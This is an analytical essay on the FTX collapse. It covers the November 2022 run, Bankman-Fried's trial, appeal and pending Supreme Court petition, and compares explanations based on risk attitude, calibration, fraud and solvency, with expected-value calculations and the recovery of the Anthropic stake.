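On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published a leaked version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers began to withdraw money from FTX and lenders to recall their new loans, according to Fortune's report of Ellison's testimony. Binance then threatened to sell its FTT. On 6 November Ellison offered on Twitter to buy all of it at $22 a token, but the offer did not calm customers or lenders. She said Bankman-Fried had told her to make it.

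That day, Bankman-Fried wrote in an internal document that FTX could cover only about a third of its customers' remaining assets. In a group chat, he put the figures at $3.9 billion out of $12 billion, a shortfall of $8.1 billion. A few hours later, on 7 November, he tweeted, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine." He also wrote that FTX had enough to cover all customer holdings and did not invest customers' assets.

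He testified that he believed the tweet because Alameda's net asset value was still about $10 billion. He deleted it when falling prices had reduced that value to only slightly above zero. So on his account, "assets are fine" meant that Alameda owned more than it owed, but customers could withdraw only if FTX had the money available.

Ellison's figures show a gap of about the same size. She testified that customers had deposited $15 billion and that FTX had only about $6.8 billion it could pay out quickly, according to Blockworks' *SBF demanded 7 versions of Alameda’s balance sheet, Ellison testifies*. The shortfall was therefore about $8.2 billion. Both of her totals are about $3 billion higher than those in the group chat. FTX may have paid out that amount in withdrawals in between, which would have lowered both totals equally.

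The shortfall was smaller than the $13.7 billion that Alameda had been using in September. Bankman-Fried was liquidating Alameda during the run, which probably reduced its debt to FTX.

Ellison explained the situation to Alameda's staff at the meeting that the employee recorded. When someone asked who had decided to repay the loans with customers' money, she said Bankman-Fried had. FTX's chief lawyer, Can Sun, testified that Bankman-Fried wanted him to find a legal argument that would excuse the missing funds. Sun told him the facts supported no such argument, and Bankman-Fried seemed "not surprised at all".

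FTX stopped withdrawals, then reopened them for customers in the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried lived. Local customers and FTX insiders withdrew millions of dollars while everyone else's accounts stayed frozen. On 11 November FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy, and John Ray replaced Bankman-Fried as FTX's chief executive. Ellison called that week the worst of her life but said she was also relieved that she no longer had to lie.

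### Conviction and appeals

Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried in December 2022, and the Bahamas extradited him to the United States. On 2 November 2023, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted him on all seven counts. It found that he had defrauded FTX's customers and Alameda's lenders, and had conspired to defraud both groups, to defraud FTX's investors, and to launder money. His lawyers proposed a sentence of about six years. In March 2024 Judge Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion.

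On appeal, Bankman-Fried challenged Kaplan's jury instruction on good faith. Kaplan had told jurors that if Bankman-Fried deliberately deceived people to get their money, an honest belief that they would eventually benefit was no excuse, even if he meant to deprive them of it only temporarily. Under that instruction, a trader who takes customers' money by deception commits fraud even if he sincerely believes that his bet has a high expected value and that he will repay everyone.

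Bankman-Fried also argued that the instruction made no sense for an exchange where some customers had agreed to lend their assets for margin trading. Parker answered that nobody had agreed to have their money transferred to Alameda under false pretences. The appeals court upheld the conviction, sentence and forfeiture on 12 June 2026. In April, Kaplan had rejected a separate request for a new trial.

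The Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026) reports that Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon a few days before the ruling. White notes that he chose the type of pardon that applies after a sentence is complete, which would restore rights such as voting but not release him early.

Bankman-Fried petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September 2026. Besides raising the question about evidence of victims' losses, he asks whether the forfeiture is an unconstitutionally large fine, since it could leave him unable to support himself after prison. In an October interview at a federal prison in Lompoc, he maintained his innocence and called the collapse "a run on the bank", according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). The government's response was due on 16 November, and as of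 late October the court had not set a date for deciding whether to hear the case.

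## Competing explanations of the FTX collapse

Bankman-Fried says that FTX was solvent and failed because of a run. Some of his critics think his attitude to risk would have ruined him sooner or later, and others blame his probability estimates. The judge who sentenced him treated the collapse as the result of a crime. Several of these accounts can be true at once, but a trader who wants to avoid the same outcome would have to change something different under each one.

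### Caring too little about risk

Seventeen days after the bankruptcy, Haghani and White argued that anyone with the attitude to risk Bankman-Fried described in public would almost surely go bust, and "pretty quickly" if they were familiar with financial markets. Even an honest trader who knows every probability exactly can lose everything by betting too much each time.

Their example is an investment with a 1% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake and a 99% chance of paying nothing. They think most affluent people would invest between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth. (Kelly's formula gives just under 1%.) Someone who maximises expected money would invest everything. Even investing 20% of one's wealth each time is far too much, because after twenty such investments there is an 82% chance of having lost 99% of the money.

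If this explanation is right, Bankman-Fried should have made bets that he accepted would probably end badly. Ellison's testimony comes close to showing this. She said he did not object to her calculations about another $3 billion of venture investments and still wanted to go ahead. She also said he was telling her to borrow as much as she could when Alameda's equity was above $40 billion, when most people would have started protecting what they had.

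But his own example was less extreme than the rule he professed. In his Twitter thread he said he would stake about half his money on a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The long-run growth rate of someone who keeps doing that is

0.1 × log 5,001 + 0.9 × log 0.5 = 0.23 per bet,

which is well below the Kelly bettor's 0.60 but still positive. Nick Maggiulli simulated the same bet for his blog, Of Dollars and Data, and found that about a quarter of such bettors were down to less than a cent after 100 rounds. That is a frightening risk to take, but it isn't near-certain ruin.

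Bankman-Fried's complaint about hedging doesn't fit this explanation well either. In September 2022 he wrote privately that Alameda's failure to hedge had cost more in expected value than the firm had ever made. A fairly priced hedge has an expected profit of zero, so a trader who cares only about expected value has no use for one unless going broke would itself lower expected value. By then, at least, he seems to have understood this, which suggests that he had earlier underestimated how likely ruin was.

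Maggiulli also quotes a thought experiment by the columnist Matt Levine, who asks whether you would accept a 1% chance of making a trillion dollars and a 99% chance of bankruptcy and life in prison. Levine assumes that the bet has a positive expected value and says Bankman-Fried was playing this game. But a 1% chance of a trillion dollars has an expected monetary value of $10 billion, and 80,000 Hours put Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $20 billion that spring. Even a risk-neutral person should refuse to swap $20 billion for that chance. Anyone who accepted would be bad at calculating expected value, rather than too devoted to maximizing it.

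### Probabilities that nobody checked

Ricki Heicklen, a former trader, argues in her Asterisk review of *Going Infinite*, Lewis's biography of Bankman-Fried, that his habit of stating beliefs as probabilities gave cover to "absurdly optimistic and self-serving claims". The probabilities seemed calculated, so people didn't ask how he had arrived at them.

Heicklen's main example dates from Alameda's early days, when the firm lost track of about $4 million worth of Ripple, a cryptocurrency. Bankman-Fried said there was an "80 percent chance" that it would eventually turn up. Heicklen criticises Lewis for reporting this without asking where the figure came from.

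The missing Ripple turned up at another exchange. Alameda had sent it there with the wrong label, and it sat there until the exchange worked out whose it was and returned it.

One correct forecast is very weak evidence of good calibration. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that events Bankman-Fried rates at 80% happen 80% of the time or only 50% of the time. After the missing Ripple turns up, the observer should raise the probability of the 80% rate from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%. It would take around 11 such forecasts to tell the two rates apart with much confidence. If the Ripple had never turned up, that would not have refuted him either, since an 80% forecast should fail one time in five.

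Heicklen's objection still holds even though the missing Ripple was recovered, because she was asking how Bankman-Fried reached his 80% estimate. The recovery also doesn't settle whether he should have told Alameda's investors. He saw no need to, although his estimate implied a 20% chance that the money was lost. Many of the colleagues who were alarmed about the missing Ripple soon left, and those who stayed may have concluded that he had been right not to worry.

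Two of his other forecasts also have known or nearly known results. He said he had given FTX a 20% chance of being at all successful, and it was very successful for three years. In February 2022 he put the chance that he would give away less than $1 billion at below 10%, but he will almost certainly give away less than that. If we count that forecast as 10%, the average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time. But three remarks from interviews and a biography are not a fair sample. And of the two bad misses, the FTX forecast was too pessimistic, unless his original estimate was higher and he remembered it as 20% because that made a better story.

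Heicklen has better evidence of careless arithmetic, though the sums are tiny. When Bankman-Fried was an intern at Jane Street, the firm let interns bet against each other and capped each one's losses at $100 a day. He made a bet with another intern on the largest loss any intern would have that day, and stood to profit if it was above $65. He then paid other interns $1 each to flip a coin with him for nearly $100. As soon as he won the first flip, somebody had lost about as much as the rules allowed. He flipped three more times anyway, and each flip cost him $1 on average and gained him nothing. (The story reached Lewis from Bankman-Fried, who seems to have told it as an example of ruthless maximising.)

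Heicklen finds the same thing at FTX. Sam Bankman-Fried paid the television investor Kevin O'Leary $15 million for endorsements and a virtual lunch, and explained the choice by saying "he came to us". Heicklen had seen some of this world herself, having nearly taken a job at a crypto firm Bankman-Fried funded and later worked for a non-profit his foundation paid for.

A dated list of his forecasts and their results would be the best evidence for her explanation. The most useful entry would be the probability he gave in late 2021 to the crash that Ellison analysed. If he put it at 2%, he was probably badly calibrated. If he put it at 30% and invested the $3 billion anyway, Haghani and White's explanation is better.

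### Fraud with a mathematical vocabulary

Another explanation is that Bankman-Fried took customers' money because he could and lied to keep it. On this view, expected-value calculations had little to do with the collapse, and he cited them for show or as an excuse.

The dates support this view. Well before the 2022 crash, FTX had exempted Alameda from automatic liquidation, advertised an invented insurance fund and hidden a large trading loss. Even a reckless gambler doesn't need to do any of that if he is honest. According to White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried*, Kaplan also found at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had lied to the jury, including by claiming he hadn't known that the June 2022 loan repayments would require Alameda to borrow from FTX.

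Bankman-Fried thought about which explanation would serve him best. White quotes a private document, headed "random probably bad ideas", in which he considered leaning in to the story that improbable "tail risk crashes" caused the collapse. This is a good reason to discount what he has said since the collapse about his motives, but not what he said years earlier.

Kaplan thought that Bankman-Fried's calculations were real and had led to the crime, although people sometimes cite him for the view that the mathematics was only an excuse. In remarks reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Kaplan called Bankman-Fried "a math nerd" who looked at decisions in terms of expected value, even the decision to risk getting caught. "That was the game," Kaplan said. "It's his nature."

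Marc Mukasey, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, said his client made decisions "with math in his head" and without malice. The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, replied that this meant Bankman-Fried would do it again if he thought the mathematics justified it. Judge Kaplan seemed to agree with Roos, and said that expected value could just as easily be called cost-benefit analysis, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). But Kaplan rejected the claim of altruism and thought Bankman-Fried wanted political influence. Bankman-Fried had spent over $93 million on political donations, according to Fortune.

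Kaplan, the sentencing judge, could only infer what Bankman-Fried was thinking, and he relied partly on Ellison's memory of private conversations. But there is also written evidence that Bankman-Fried used this language in private. His complaint about hedging was in a document for Wang and Singh, who already knew about the missing money and whom he did not need to impress.

It is still unclear whether Bankman-Fried did the calculations before making his decisions, since people often decide what they want and then find numbers to support it. A case where the numbers came out badly and he gave up something he wanted would suggest that the calculations came first. Ellison's analysis was the best-documented opportunity for him to do this, but he kept spending. He may have thought the crash was unlikely, or he may never have intended to let the analysis change his plans.

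### A solvent exchange and a run

Bankman-Fried's own explanation is that the run left FTX short of cash but not of assets, and that customers would have got everything back if they had waited. He testified that Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion, even counting the $8 billion it owed FTX. Some of what he says is true, including that FTX had millions of users and about $1 billion a year in revenue.

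Lewis partly agrees. He told *60 Minutes* that FTX was "a great real business", unlike Bernie Madoff's Ponzi scheme, and that without a run "they'd still be sitting there making tons of money". But he has declined to say whether there was criminal intent.

In a tweet that White reproduces, Bankman-Fried defined solvency as having more assets than liabilities. White calls this definition novel, which is a little unfair, because American bankruptcy law also treats a company as insolvent if its debts exceed the value of its property. But the law requires a fair valuation, which would have marked down Alameda's tokens because they were hard to sell and so not much use for paying debts. Even at market prices, the $10 billion surplus had almost vanished by the time Bankman-Fried deleted his tweet that assets were fine.

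A run also can't bankrupt an exchange that holds all its customers' deposits. Banks are vulnerable to runs because they lend deposits out, as their customers know. FTX promised in its terms not to lend out customers' digital assets, and if it had kept that promise, it could have repaid everyone that same week. The run therefore explains why FTX failed in November 2022 but not why $8 billion was missing.

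Lewis's claim about what would have happened without a run is harder to dismiss. Even if all of FTX's revenue had been profit, it would have needed about eight years to fill an $8 billion hole. Rising crypto prices could have filled it faster, and prices rose a great deal in 2023 and 2024. So FTX might have survived if customers had left their money in place for another year or two. Maggiulli answers that a man with Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk would have lost the money some other way, which is plausible but impossible to test.

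### What creditors got back

The bankruptcy court valued customers' claims at prices on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. Under the plan the court approved in October 2024, customers owed up to $50,000 received about 119% of that value, starting in February 2025. They made up the great majority of creditors. Customers with larger claims waited longer, and those of the main international exchange had received 78% by the end of September 2025.

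Whether 119% is a full repayment depends on what the customer had deposited. A customer with $10,000 in cash got $11,900 after 27 months, a return of about 8% a year. A customer with one bitcoin got about $20,000, enough to buy about a fifth of a bitcoin in February 2025. By 20 November 2026 the price had fallen to $58,787, and $20,000 would buy about a third of a bitcoin.

In May 2024 the bankruptcy managers estimated that FTX owed about $11 billion and would have between $14.5 billion and $16.3 billion to distribute. The estimate is the best evidence for Bankman-Fried's claim, but it compares debts at November 2022 prices with assets at 2024 prices. Suppose an exchange takes a customer's bitcoin when it is worth $17,000, sells it, and buys something that doubles to $34,000. Meanwhile bitcoin rises to $60,000. At the old bitcoin price, the exchange has twice what it owes, but it doesn't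 have enough to give the customer the bitcoin back.

Rising prices account for a large part of the surplus. The managers sold 25–30 million Solana tokens in 2024 at about $64 each, for a total of $1.6–1.9 billion. On the day of the bankruptcy filing, those tokens were worth about $16 each, or less than $500 million in total. The gain on the tokens and the profit on the Anthropic stake together added at least $2 billion.

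In March 2024, Kaplan rejected "entirely" the argument that there had been no loss. White points out that full repayment was still speculative then. The later payments weaken the claim that customers permanently lost all of the $8 billion, but people who needed their savings in 2023 did not have them.

### The Anthropic stake

In October 2021 a company linked to Alameda committed $500 million to Anthropic, founded that year, for a roughly 13.5% stake. That stake now looks like the strongest evidence that Bankman-Fried's bets were good.

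| Date | What happened | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Alameda-linked company commits the money | $0.5bn |
| 2024 | Bankruptcy managers sell it in two rounds | $1.34bn |
| Mid-November 2026 | Anthropic proposes a top price of $78 a share | About $35bn |
| 19 November 2026 | First day of trading closes at $97.17 | $43.3bn |

The last figure is from Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) and assumes that each original share has become ten. It is 87 times the purchase price and more than five times the missing $8 billion. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that Bankman-Fried criticised the managers in a recent interview for selling. Jane Street, where he had been an intern, was one of the buyers.

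A rise of this size is some evidence that the investment was good when he made it, but less than it seems. Suppose the stake had a small chance of rising 87-fold and would otherwise become worthless. If the chance was 1%, each dollar invested was worth 87 cents on average, so the bet was bad. If it was 2%, each dollar was worth $1.74 on average, so the bet was excellent. Success is twice as likely in the second case, so an observer who initially thought the two cases equally likely should now see a two-thirds chance that the bet was good and a one-third chance that it was bad and he got lucky.

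Using the Anthropic stake to represent all of Bankman-Fried's investments weakens the evidence further. He also put customers' money into a bitcoin miner, an online bank and many other things, and people discuss Anthropic because it did best. A fair test would include everything he bought and judge each purchase by its price and odds at the time.

Whether the managers' sale of Solana at $64 looks like a mistake also depends on the date. It looked like a terrible one when Solana rose to $293 in January 2025, but the price was back at $68.50 on 20 November 2026. The managers' decision and what they knew when they made it stayed the same throughout. They had to raise cash for creditors, and they sold the Anthropic stake for 2.7 times what it cost.

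The stake also couldn't have saved FTX in November 2022. To cover the shortfall, FTX would have had to sell it within days for 16 times its purchase price. Bankman-Fried could have collected the $43 billion only if customers who thought they could withdraw at any time had left their money in place for four years.

### Why the ability to repay didn't matter in court

Parker rejected Bankman-Fried's repayment argument mainly based on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, a person who uses an important false statement to get someone to hand over money or property commits fraud, even without intending to leave the victim poorer. The federal wire fraud law does not mention loss.

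Bankman-Fried therefore defrauded FTX's customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, whether or not he could repay it later. The jury had in any case heard his claim that Alameda could repay the money.

The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether FTX was solvent. A court could accept every figure Bankman-Fried gives and still uphold the verdict.

### The June 2022 repayments as a bet

Using customers' money to repay Alameda's lenders kept both companies operating for five more months. Whether this had a positive expected value depends on how likely the companies were to survive and whose gains and losses are counted. The calculation below illustrates this using some invented numbers.

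Alameda's net assets were about $10 billion in June 2022, at market prices. Assume that the owners keep this if the companies survive and get nothing if they fail. Assume also that stopping in June would have bankrupted Alameda but left the owners with $1 billion from their other holdings. If *p* is the chance of survival, carrying on is better for the owners when

*p* × $10 billion > $1 billion,

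so they need only a 10% chance.

About $4.5 billion of the repayments came from FTX's customers. Suppose the customers lose that amount if the companies fail. Counting them as well, carrying on is better when

*p* × $10 billion − (1 − *p*) × $4.5 billion > $1 billion,

which requires a chance of at least 5.5/14.5, or 38%.

The $10 billion is probably too high because the tokens were hard to sell, so the table also shows lower values. The last column uses the whole $8 billion missing in November, for readers who think stopping in June would have saved all of it.

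| Owners' stake if the companies survive | Owners only | Customers lose $4.5bn on failure | Customers lose $8bn on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| $5bn | 20% | 58% | 69% |
| $2bn | 50% | 85% | 90% |

Lenders complicate the result, because they got the money that customers lost. If the lenders would otherwise have lost the full $4.5 billion, failure only shifts that loss from them to the customers, and the break-even chance in the first case falls to about 7%. The lenders' real gain was smaller, since Alameda had other assets and several lenders relied on a false balance sheet to lend to it again. Still, counting their gain weakens the case for condemning the repayments on total dollars alone. The total also leaves out that the lenders had charged interest for taking a risk, while the customers had been promised there was no risk.

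Nobody knows the chance of survival in June, but suppose it was 25%. A trader who knew this and counted only the owners' gains and losses would repay the loans, while one who also counted the customers' would refuse. To approve the repayments, the second trader would have to overestimate the chance of survival by at least 13 percentage points.

### Which explanations can be true together

Indifference to risk and overestimated probabilities are compatible explanations. Each makes a trader bet more, and together they do more damage than either alone. The disagreement is over whether correcting only one would have prevented the collapse. Haghani and White's argument implies that a perfectly calibrated Bankman-Fried would still have gone bust, just later. Heicklen's implies that someone with accurate probabilities might have seen that many of his bets were not worth making, even for a risk-neutral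 person.

Both explanations are also compatible with fraud. Haghani and White acknowledge this in a footnote, where they explain that they are discussing how Bankman-Fried might bet his own money and that nothing they write justifies misusing anyone else's. He could have stolen because he calculated that stealing would be profitable, which is roughly what Kaplan thought had happened. Both explanations do conflict with the view that his calculations were only for show. If that view is right, better probabilities would not have changed his decisions, because he wasn't using the ones he had.

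All of this is compatible with the run if the run only triggered the collapse. But Lewis goes further and claims that FTX would still be making money without the run, which contradicts Maggiulli's view that ruin was a matter of time.

Bankman-Fried's claim that he learned of Alameda's $8 billion debt to FTX only in October 2022 is harder to reconcile with the rest. If it were true, he could not have weighed the risk to customers in June, so the repayments could not have been a deliberate bet. The claim fits his testimony that his biggest mistake was having no risk management team, but not his colleagues' testimony about that June.
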